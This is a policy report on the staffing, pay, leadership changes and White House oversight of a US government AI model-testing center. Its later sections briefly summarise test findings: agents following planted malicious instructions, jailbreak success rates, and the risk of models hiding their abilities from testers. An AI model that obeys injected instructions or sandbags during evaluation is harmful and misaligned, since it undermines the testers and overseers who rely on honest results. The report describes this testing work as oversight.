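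NIST filled this post by *direct hire*, a faster process for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. Managers do not have to rank applicants or give preference to veterans. NIST has used the process for years, and in 2019 it gained wider authority to use it for senior scientific and engineering jobs, ExecutiveGov (2019) reported.

Applicants must still be US citizens, pass a drug test and disclose their finances. They also need at least a year of specialized experience, paid or unpaid, and a degree cannot substitute for it. For a post on the Applied Systems team, NIST also wanted a record of peer-reviewed research.

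New employees may have to serve a one-year trial period, and they lose their jobs at the end of it unless NIST certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Officials may consider "the needs and interests of the agency" as well as the employee's performance. Trump introduced this rule across the government in April 2025. Before then, employees normally passed the trial period unless the agency acted to end their appointments. Because a superior can now end an appointment by doing nothing, it is easy to remove a first-year tester whose results are unwelcome.

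### NIST's 15 technical experts

In 2022 Congress gave NIST the power to hire scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual rules on appointments and pay. The U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* (2024) limits these hires to 15 people and caps their salaries at the vice president's official rate, about $290,000. The power expires on 9 August 2027, though some of the codification bills would extend it.

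The 15 places are for all of NIST, so the center has to compete for them with laboratories working on subjects such as quantum computing. It would also struggle to pay for all 15 experts, because at the maximum salary, and with benefits adding 37%, they would cost about $6 million a year, or three-fifths of its appropriation.

NIST has more freedom to set ordinary salaries than many agencies. It runs its own personnel system, which began as an experiment in the 1980s and was extended indefinitely by Congress in 1996. The system links raises to performance, and its few broad pay bands let managers offer strong candidates higher starting salaries. Salaries still cannot exceed the federal pay cap.

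### Borrowed staff and outside researchers

The center can also work with people NIST does not employ. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest researcher arrangements and nonprofit collaborations alongside federal jobs. The Applied Systems team takes part in a National Academies research associateship program that accepts applications in February and August.

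Other agencies can lend employees to the center, and the TRAINS taskforce gives it access to their specialists without a formal transfer. Universities and nonprofits can lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, but AI companies cannot. The table shows the main options.

| Type of staff | Usual length of service | Main difficulty for the center |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent employee | No end date | Federal pay is low for AI experts |
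| Term employee | Up to four years | The employee must compete again to stay |
| Critical technical expert | Set in the appointment | NIST has only 15 places |
| Employee of another agency | Set by agreement | The home agency can call the person back |
| Fellow from a university or nonprofit | Up to four years | The home institution must agree to the loan |
| Guest researcher or associate | Often one year, renewable | The person cannot make official decisions |

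Associates can cost much less than federal employees. NIST's AI Technology Group, which is separate from the center, offered $80,000 for a one-year post, according to a NIST notice. NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertised a similar role for an AI scientist working on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The role is part of a program that gives researchers experience and financial support.

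Outside organizations can also build tests for the center. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. It was Scale's first benchmark under its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such partnerships save the center some of the work of writing tests. But Scale also sells services to AI developers, so the center still needs its own chemists to check the quality of the questions.

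### Federal pay and developers' pay

The center's recent job postings offered salaries up to the cap for most federal employees. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* offered a research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200 in December 2025. Two months later, NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) offered slightly more, because the government had raised its pay scales in January.

New PhDs at AI companies often receive total compensation of twice the pay cap for most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Twice the 2025 cap would be about $390,000. Compensation at AI companies often includes shares as well as salary.

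In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, puts the top of the federal pay scales at about $250,000, roughly a cabinet secretary's salary. The institute says even average AI specialists earn far more than that in industry.

| Position | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Average technical post in NIST's 2027 request for the center | About $153,000 |
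| Center research scientist, December 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 |
| Center agent security researcher, February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 |
| NIST critical technical expert | Up to about $290,000 |
| New PhD at an AI company | Often about $390,000, including shares |

Even with the special authority for technical experts, the center would pay a new PhD about $100,000 less than they can often earn in industry, and the gap would be larger for senior researchers.

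Some people accept the lower pay. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer. It also reported that the center was widely thought to have some of Washington's strongest technical talent. The center can offer experts early access to several companies' unreleased models and a chance to advise the government, which no single developer can match. But it cannot count on these benefits to attract enough people with the right skills.

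### The case for tours of duty

At the House hearing in July 2026, Kratsios proposed "tours of duty", or limited periods of government service. An engineer who would refuse a government salary for a whole career might accept it for two years. Kratsios acknowledged that even this approach "does require resources".

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) makes a related argument about emergencies, when the government may need specialists within days but typically takes months to hire them. The institute argues that keeping hundreds of experts on staff at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and that existing pay ceilings would probably prevent it. AI also changes so quickly that experts who left the field several years ago may no longer know how the latest systems work. The institute still considers permanent staff important, and its proposal is meant to supplement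 them.

Short tours have drawbacks for a testing body. A tester on a two-year tour may spend months waiting for a security clearance and learning the center's methods, then leave just as the work becomes easier. If most staff rotate, few will remember why the center chose a particular test or how an earlier model performed on it.

Tours could also affect the testers' independence. An engineer who plans to return to industry may be reluctant to anger a possible employer. Federal ethics rules require employees who are looking for a job with a company to stay out of matters that affect it. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, this rule could keep a small team's best specialist out of an important test. But an engineer who can easily get a better-paid job has less to fear from a superior who wants to soften a finding.

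Because of the one-year trial period, someone on a two-year tour could spend half of it without full protection against dismissal, and someone on a one-year tour could spend all of it without that protection.

### Why new offices have the most to lose

Probationary employees are usually in their first year or two in a job, and they include recently promoted staff (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*, 2025). They have fewer appeal rights than other employees, so an administration that wants to cut staff quickly can start with them.

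Dismissing first-year employees affects new offices most. Suppose an established laboratory has 200 employees, 16 of them hired in the past year, and a new office has 30, all hired in the past year. If both have to dismiss everyone in their first year, the laboratory loses 8% of its staff and the new office loses all 30 people, regardless of how well they work or how urgently the government needs them.

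In early 2025 the institute was still new. The department had named the institute's first leaders only in February 2024, and in mid-2024 NIST was still advertising for a Supervisory Management and Program Analyst to coordinate its relations with companies and other agencies. Anyone who took such a job was in their first year when the cuts began.

NIST's CHIPS offices, which distributed money for semiconductor factories and research, were also vulnerable to the cuts. Congress had created the program in August 2022, and NIST had staffed it quickly, partly by direct hire.

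### The forecast of 19 February 2025

On 19 February 2025, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that all its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. The 497 would have been about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 federal employees at the time. Axios described the institute as "gutted", although NIST had not yet made the cuts.

Bloomberg reported more cautiously the same day that NIST might dismiss up to about 500 people and that officials had not settled the final number. Some employees had already been told in person or by phone that they would lose their jobs. Bloomberg said staff at the institute "could" also face cuts, but gave no number for them.

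Two days later, Frazier (2025) argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that the plan would undermine Trump's goal of American leadership in AI. He wrote that the government was already short of AI experts and had reported hiring only 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 under a program Biden started. He also expected the apparent lack of job security to discourage others from joining.

Frazier argued that losing NIST staff would make Trump's policies harder to carry out too, because NIST mainly implements policies that others set. He was responding to a possible defense of the cuts, that removing more cautious officials would let AI develop faster.

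His article overstated the number of AI experts at risk by counting all of the roughly 500 employees as AI specialists, when many of them worked on semiconductor subsidies. But his warning about recruitment does not depend on that number, because potential applicants could see that even employees who kept their jobs had spent days or weeks expecting to lose them.

### The dismissals in March 2025

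Axios reported on 4 March that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees that month, about 15% of the number forecast.

| | Forecast on 19 February | Reported outcome on 4 March |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissals at NIST** | 497 | 73 |
| **CHIPS offices** | 57% of the incentives staff and 67% of the research staff | 42 people |
| **Postdoctoral researchers** | 74 | Presumably none, since no technical staff lost their jobs |
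| **The institute** | "Gutted" | No number given |

Axios reported that the dismissals included "no technical staff". If that is correct, NIST did not dismiss any of the institute's model testers in this round. But 31 of the 73 people dismissed worked outside the CHIPS offices, and Axios did not report where. Some may have handled the institute's agreements, budget or relations with other agencies, and losing them could leave the testers with more administrative work.

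Axios based both articles on unnamed sources, and its later count covers only one week. That count is still better evidence of what happened than the February forecast, which described a plan. The plan to remove nearly 500 people at once had clearly changed, but officials could have dismissed more people later, and some of those in the plan may have left by other means.

The dismissals led to lawsuits, including one by 19 states and the District of Columbia. In that case, a federal judge in Maryland ordered the Commerce Department and 17 other agencies on 13 March to reinstate probationary employees temporarily. An appeals court suspended the reinstatements on 9 April, and the department began dismissing people again the next day. In September the appeals court ruled that the states had no right to bring the case.

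A federal judge in California separately ruled that the government's personnel office had acted unlawfully by directing agencies to dismiss probationary employees, but he did not order the agencies to rehire them. These rulings gave little lasting protection to employees who had already lost their jobs at NIST.

### Resignations and the hiring freeze

The count of 73 leaves out employees who resigned. On 28 January 2025, the personnel office offered most federal employees the chance to resign and keep their pay until the end of September. Employees had until 6 February to accept, but a court delayed the deadline and the offer closed on 12 February, a week before Axios reported the planned cuts at NIST. Many agencies repeated the offer in the spring, after employees had seen that they might lose their jobs if they stayed.

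These resignations were legally voluntary, but the reasons for them varied. One tester might have taken the offer because a developer had already offered her a better job, and another because she expected to be fired. The center would lose an expert in both cases, but the threatened cuts would have caused only the second loss.

Trump had also frozen civilian hiring on 20 January, with exceptions for work such as national security. He extended the freeze until mid-October 2025 and then replaced it with tighter controls on new appointments.

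The center was recruiting again by December 2025, when it advertised for a research scientist. In February 2026 it sought an engineer or scientist to work on the security of AI agents. But by 30 September none of its six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Only the research associateship program remained open, through the Applied Systems team.

NIST did not give a reason. The center may have filled its vacancies, or officials may have been waiting for the 2027 budget, which would add 34 posts if Congress approved the president's request. If NIST already knew of the plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, it may have wanted to know who would manage new employees before hiring them.

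### How many people work at the center

NIST's careers page describes the center's teams as small but gives no headcount, so staff size has to be estimated from other figures.

- **NIST's AI program.** The program's equivalent of 67 full-time staff in fiscal 2025 included people doing AI work elsewhere in NIST, so the center probably had considerably fewer employees.
- **The center's budget.** The center's appropriation could cover about 38 technical employees only if it spent almost nothing on computing. The center does buy computing and outside services, so it probably pays for fewer people than this.
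- **The British comparison.** The UK AI Security Institute has said it has more than 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory, a website about AI. If Transformer's ratio of more than three to one also describes technical employees, the center had about 30 in July 2026.

The center therefore probably has a few dozen employees at most. Borrowed specialists and guest researchers, who may be on another organization's payroll, could make the working staff larger. These estimates are too rough to show whether the center grew or shrank after the 2025 cuts.

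The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in an article carried by ABC News, that the center "has experienced departures", but did not say how many people had left. Two directors left in 2026, one of them within days of taking the job.

The three officials the White House planned to move might keep working on AI testing. According to CNA, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leadership should be closer to White House decisions on AI. But three senior people make up a large share of management in an office with six teams, and more White House work would leave them less time to supervise tests and train new employees.

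### The effect on testing

The center kept testing models after the 2025 cuts. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, NIST reported, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations in total. It also assessed GLM-5.2, which NIST says Z.ai released on 16 June. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that its testing and research had continued as before.

This rules out the most serious outcome that the word "gutted" suggested, because an office that had lost most of its technical staff could not easily have kept up this work, especially during a hiring freeze. The continued work also fits the report that NIST dismissed no technical staff in March 2025.

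The center might have done more without the threat of cuts. It may have run fewer tests on each model, repeated fewer surprising results or lost a specialist whose work nobody else could do. The total of more than 40 evaluations would not show this, because a quick check and a month-long study each count as one. The center has also automated some of its work, so it could complete more tests with fewer people.

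Voluntary departures may have harmed testing more than the dismissals did. The center loses the same knowledge when a specialist in biological risks leaves for a developer as when NIST dismisses one, and it has to hire a replacement at a lower salary than the developer pays. Measuring the damage from the cuts would require knowing how many testers the center had in January and December 2025, who left in between and why.

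### Staffing at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute's technical staff include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, according to AI Directory. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so it can keep larger teams of specialists and assign several people to a model in the short period before its release.

By Transformer's figures, the British institute has up to about twice as much money per employee as the US center. It could spend the extra money on higher salaries, computing or outside research.

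Transformer also found that OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the center. The institute's larger staff may help explain the difference. But developers decide what to include in these documents, and the center reports its results to them in confidence, so it may have found problems that the companies did not mention.

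The administration's AI Action Plan gave the center 17 tasks, from national security tests to voluntary standards. If the center has about 30 technical employees, it has fewer than two per task. The Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and technology policy, estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year, close to the British institute's budget, to complete the tasks related to the country's readiness for AI.

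The think tank also wants Congress to create a foundation that would support NIST and help pay for programs that recruit skilled people. A foundation could raise private money and might work faster than the appropriations process. But if AI developers became major donors, they could be paying to recruit the people who test their models.

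## Who appoints, removes and directs the center's leaders

The center's few dozen employees work under a director whom the commerce secretary can replace at any time. Between April and July 2026, the Commerce Department chose three people in turn to run the center: an AI researcher, a former Energy Department official and the head of NIST.

### What kind of post the director holds

A hearing paper by the House Science Committee (2026) describes the center as "established within NIST", which makes its director a NIST official. By law, the secretary of commerce appoints NIST's staff, so he picks the center's director. The president can tell him whom to pick, and the White House usually vets candidates for senior political posts.

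Congress never created the directorship, so it has set no qualifications, term or rules for removal. The department can choose between several kinds of appointment:

- **Career executive.** The candidate wins a competition, and a panel outside the department reviews the winner's qualifications. After a year's probation, the department needs a reason such as misconduct or poor performance to dismiss the person.
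- **Political executive.** The department picks someone without a competition and can dismiss that person at any time.
- **Limited-term executive.** The appointment lasts up to three years, but the department can end it sooner.
- **Acting head.** The secretary gives the director's duties to someone who already holds another post.

It is unclear which kind the department used for its recent directors. Even a career executive would have little security as director, because the protection covers federal employment rather than a particular job. The secretary could move the person to another post at the same pay and appoint someone else. A new secretary would have to wait 120 days before moving the person against their will.

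No statute requires cause to remove the director, so under the usual rule, the official who appoints the director can also remove them. The Supreme Court recognized this rule in *Ex parte Hennen* (1839). A federal judge in Louisiana had dismissed his clerk to give the job to a friend, while admitting that the clerk had done it well. The Court held that it could not interfere with the dismissal.

The department also has no deadline for filling the post. Federal law generally limits acting service to 210 days, but only in jobs that require Senate confirmation. Raman, the NIST director, could therefore remain the center's acting head indefinitely. Lutnick could remove him from that role, but only the president could dismiss him from NIST.

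### The center's heads since 2024

| Head | Time in charge | Reason given or reported for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | None tied publicly to the change of president |
| Unclear | February 2025 to April 2026 | Unclear |
| Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026, if he took office at all | Past work at Anthropic, according to press reports |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | The post was always temporary, according to a Commerce official |
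| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Still in charge |

Kelly had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House. She announced her departure on 5 February 2025, 16 days after Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. New administrations often replace the people their predecessors chose for such posts, so her departure is weak evidence of pressure on the institute's findings.

But the new administration was cool toward the institute. It did not invite the institute's staff to an international AI summit in Paris that month, according to Axios' *how ai safety is dying in government* (2025). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

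It is unclear who ran the center for the next 14 months, during which Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mission. Straight Arrow's headline *Third AI leader out in a year* might mean that another director left before Burns, but the third "AI leader" could instead be David Sacks, who stepped down as the White House's AI adviser earlier in 2026 and never ran the center.

### Why the department dropped Collin Burns

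Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic. In April 2026 the department chose him to lead the center and replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he took office.

According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow says he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) instead cites unnamed sources who said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department selected Fall. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

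Neither Mitchell's sources nor the official explained the change of mind. The Post's explanation for why Burns lost the job fits the circumstances, since Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. But the administration has not publicly confirmed that explanation.

Burns's past employment at Anthropic was also a legitimate concern. Federal ethics rules generally bar new employees for a year from specific matters involving a recent employer, unless the agency authorizes them to take part. Anthropic is one of the few developers whose models the center most needs to test, so Burns might have had to leave some important decisions to a deputy.

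But the department could have anticipated this problem when it chose him and handled it with a recusal or a waiver. If the White House removed him because of its quarrel with Anthropic, the decision could discourage other candidates. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and they cannot predict which company the administration will quarrel with next.

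### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, Bennet reported. Just before his appointment, he was an adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. His earlier posts were mostly in research management rather than AI testing.

On 20 July 2026 the department confirmed that Fall was resigning. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the administration did not disclose why. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary.

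In April, the department did not describe Fall as an interim choice. Its statement to Mitchell called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. The official also told Axios that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, which means the department was looking for a successor before it announced Fall's departure. This supports the claim that the department wanted someone else in the long run, but it could have decided that as late as June.

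Fall left soon after a dispute involving the center. In June the department used export controls to block Anthropic's new models for two to three weeks because of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic said researchers from the center had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Mitchell described the dispute in her July article on the resignation but did not report that it caused Fall to leave.

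### Arvind Raman as acting head

Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was himself new to government science. He became director of NIST on 30 June, less than three weeks before he also took charge of the center.

The department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". On 8 November, 16 weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant. The department does not appear to have named anyone since.

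Raman has the authority to run the center, but he also runs the rest of NIST. A full-time director would have more time to plan tests, recruit staff and argue for the center's share of funding. A director who expected to stay for several years could also take on work that takes a year or two to produce results. An acting head has less reason to start such work, since a successor may change course.

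### Direction from outside the chain of command

Officials outside the center's formal chain of command have also had a large influence on AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described several of them in June, while Fall was still running the center:

- **Susie Wiles**, then White House chief of staff, helped reopen contact with Anthropic after hearing concerns about the effect its Mythos model could have on the financial sector.
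- **Scott Bessent**, the treasury secretary, had raised those concerns with her.
- **Ryan Baasch**, of the National Economic Council, carried on the work of Sacks and another departing adviser, Sriram Krishnan. He had worked with them to promote federal preemption of state AI laws.
- **Sean Cairncross**, the national cyber director, held technical meetings on AI and clashed with Bessent.

The center sometimes had no visible role in the resulting decisions. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the center, NDTV reported.

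By then Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. Under the October plan that CNA relayed, the three senior officials moving to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

### The informal reporting line

On 8 November the Associated Press reported another request, for the center's officials to report informally to an unnamed White House office.

The Associated Press report relies on two former government officials who knew about the conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Because they had left government, they may have heard about the request secondhand. The report also described the conversations as ongoing, so the details may have changed. But a month earlier, The Information had relied on current officials for its account of the planned transfers. The two reports describe different arrangements, but together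 they make it likely that the White House was seeking closer control of the center.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center, so it neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement. It said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

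An informal reporting line gives White House staff no new legal powers. Raman and Lutnick could still assign the center's work, and a tester would formally have to follow their instructions over conflicting ones from the White House. In practice, few civil servants would ignore a request from an office that speaks for the president, especially if Lutnick had approved the arrangement.

Such an arrangement also depends heavily on who holds each post. In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. If the three officials did move, one of the two people they were meant to report to was replaced within weeks. Davies may want a different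 relationship with the center, and Congress would have no say in it.

### Political pressure or a stronger voice

Critics of the arrangement fear that it could politicize the center's findings. For example, a tester might tell a White House adviser that an unreleased American model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The adviser may also be responsible for promoting American AI, and may have spoken to the developer's chief executive that morning. The adviser could then phone the tester and suggest softer wording before Raman or anyone outside the government had read the original. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such roles.

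Congress would have difficulty investigating an exchange like this one. Presidents often claim executive privilege over advice to their closest aides, and an informal conversation may leave no document to request. By August, the center had also stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders could not check its public reports for changes.

Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's findings can do little good if they reach decision-makers after a model's release or if a department official summarizes them badly. The White House official who described the planned transfers cited coordination problems of this kind, and the center's absence from Gold Eagle suggests that the problems were real.

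The case that closer ties bring the center more money is weaker. The administration had requested a larger budget for the center before these arrangements became public, and the White House's stopgap funding requests in November apparently included no exception for the center, despite the closer ties.

If the president's advisers pay more attention to the center's results, companies and officials have more to gain by influencing those results. The center could reduce this risk by completing a written finding, signed by the testers, before anyone discusses it with the White House. Advisers could still reject the finding, but they could not easily change it without leaving evidence. No statute requires the center to do this.

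### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, considers AI a national security issue and opposes pausing its development.

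Under its charter, the Force has three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Hegseth are members, while Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

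The Force has 120 days to report on:

- the risks of AI, including threats to cybersecurity, biosecurity, the water supply and sectors such as finance and energy
- standards for advanced models
- civil liberties
- the possible harm from excessive regulation

The charter also proposes examining whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. The Force can recommend this requirement, but Congress would probably have to enact it.

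The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, but it could be due as late as early March if they began when he formally established the Force, which he had done by 8 November. The charter allows Trump to extend the Force's work or transfer it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

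According to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force was to report to Trump and Wiles. Stephen Miller has since replaced Wiles as chief of staff, so her oversight role presumably falls to him.

Neither Trump's announcement nor the press accounts of the charter describe a role for the center. When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House mentioned the Force but did not say that the center's staff report to Clayton. The White House office in the informal reporting line could be connected to the Force, or it could be Kratsios' or Davies' office.

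The center tests models for cyber and biological risks and helps write standards, and the Force has to make recommendations on all three subjects. The Force could use the center's results without controlling how the center produces them. Kupor could also make it easier for the center to hire, since his office can approve exceptions to some federal hiring rules.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He said this framing comes at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Including Ferguson, whose agency handles consumer protection, partly addresses this concern, but the charter puts an intelligence official in charge.

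Some Democrats object that the Force has no basis in statute. Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections. Trump could dissolve the Force as easily as he created it. He could also transfer its unfinished work to the center. The center would then have more work to do under an acting director, with the same $10 million a year unless Congress provided more.

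## How dependence affects what the center tests, publishes and influences

Officials above the center can affect what it tests, what it finds, what it publishes and how its findings are used in decisions. Lutnick and the White House set the center's priorities openly. According to unnamed sources, White House officials also stopped it from publishing its assessments. There is no documented case of an official altering a result. In the biggest dispute over an American model so far, the center ran tests, but senior officials made the decision with little reference to those tests.

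### What the center tests

In November 2023, the Commerce Department assigned the institute to support standards for the safety and security of AI models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could study new risks. Lutnick's mission statement of June 2025 and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 shifted the work toward national security and competition with China.

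| Subject | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biological risks of American models | Tested | Tested |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | A task of the institute | Not on Lutnick's list |
| Capabilities and security flaws of Chinese models | No published assessment | Several published assessments |
| Chinese models' agreement with Communist Party positions | Not a task | Recommended in the Action Plan |
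| Foreign regulation of American AI | Not a task | The center is to "guard against" it |
| AI tools for federal agencies | Guidance | Guidance and hands-on testing |

Tests of American models changed less than the new mission might suggest. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They measured the models' biological and cyber capabilities and their skill at software and AI development. Lutnick kept the biological and cyber work, which would probably be a priority under any administration.

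His instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" could still narrow what the center tests. Officials could read it to exclude dangers that researchers expect but have not yet observed, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers. They could also read it to include those dangers, since laboratories demonstrate risks by testing for them. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the phrase to block a test.

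The center's attention to Chinese models is a clearer effect of political direction. The Action Plan recommended that the center study how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line and publish its findings where appropriate. The plan's recommendation on testing American models for national security risks did not mention publication.

OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their 2024 agreements with the center to fit the Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. With three more agreements announced in May 2026, the center had arrangements with all five leading American developers. NIST said the center would serve as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI.

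In March 2026 the center took on another assignment, agreeing to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal purchasing, choose benchmarks and test models in the daily work of federal agencies. GSA was also drafting a contract clause that would let the government check AI products for "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. It was unclear whether the center's work would include such checks. If it did, the center's scientists would have to turn a political complaint about "woke" AI into a consistent measurement.

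Any government laboratory takes direction of this kind, and Chinese models are a reasonable subject because American companies can download and use them. But new assignments take staff time away from other testing, and a center with a few dozen employees cannot take them on as easily as a large laboratory can. The center has not published a list of tests it wanted to run and could not, so outsiders cannot tell what the new assignments displaced.

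### Whether officials have altered a finding

The 2026 press reports on the center describe a halt in publication, a removed web page and the loss of two directors. None describes an official changing a score, softening a conclusion or ordering testers to repeat a test until the result changed. The critics quoted in the Associated Press report carried by ABC News worried about what might happen but did not claim it already had.

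This is only weak evidence that officials have not changed results. An outsider could detect a changed result by comparing the published version with the original, or by repeating the test. The center has given its results on American models mostly to the developers and other government offices, so there is usually no published version to compare. A developer would have little reason to complain if an official had made its model look safer.

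Officials can also influence how the public understands a finding without altering it. When the center published its first assessment of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Lutnick said it showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The technical results appeared alongside his comments, so readers could judge how far the results supported him.

### What outsiders can check

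The DeepSeek assessment compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. Its main findings were:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.
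- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

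Outsiders can check much of this because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. A university with enough computing power could run the same models on the public benchmarks and compare the scores. It could not repeat the center's private tests, but keeping those tests private prevents developers from training their models on the questions.

Outsiders can also question the comparison itself, because three of the four American models run on their developers' servers, where extra filters may stop a malicious request. A downloaded model has no such filters unless the user adds them. This difference may explain part of the gap on jailbreaking. The gap still matters to a company choosing between the products, but it does not show that the Chinese developer trained its model less carefully.

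The choice of narratives is more open to dispute. A computer security benchmark can have a clear test of success, such as whether the model broke into the target machine. But someone has to decide which political statements count as "misleading", and a superior could influence that decision without changing any scores directly.

The center later assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which are also open-weight models, so outsiders can also try to repeat that work. They have much less opportunity to repeat the center's pre-release tests.

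| Part of an assessment | Chinese open-weight model | Unreleased American model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Anyone can download it | Only the developer and invited testers have it |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Outsiders can repeat the tests | Outsiders must wait for the release |
| Tests with safeguards removed | Outsiders can often remove them | Only testers with special access can do this |
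| Private benchmarks | Outsiders cannot repeat the tests | Outsiders cannot repeat the tests |
| A result the government withholds | Another laboratory may find it | Only the developer may know of it |

Interference would therefore be easiest to hide in the center's work on unreleased American models, where its results could also do the most damage to American companies.

The institute did publish results on such models in 2024, with the developers' cooperation. Its joint report with the British institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published a few weeks after Anthropic released the model, found that publicly known jailbreaks got around the safeguards in most of the American institute's tests. A voluntary agreement can therefore allow a critical public report, as long as the developer accepts it and the government wants to publish.

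### The removed announcement

Within six days of announcing the May 2026 agreements, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the link first led to an error page and later to the center's home page. The department and the White House did not immediately explain the removal.

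A month later, people familiar with the matter said White House officials had told the center to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times.

The text called the center the industry's main contact for testing, but the June order gave the leading roles to other agencies. Officials still negotiating those roles may not have wanted a public document that seemed to settle them.

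The removal shows that the White House could overrule the department on what the center told the public, even about an agreement that Lutnick had approved. It did not cancel the agreements or change any test results, and journalists had already reported the contents.

### The halt in publication

According to the same Wall Street Journal report, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the June order. The center could still test models and share the results inside the government.

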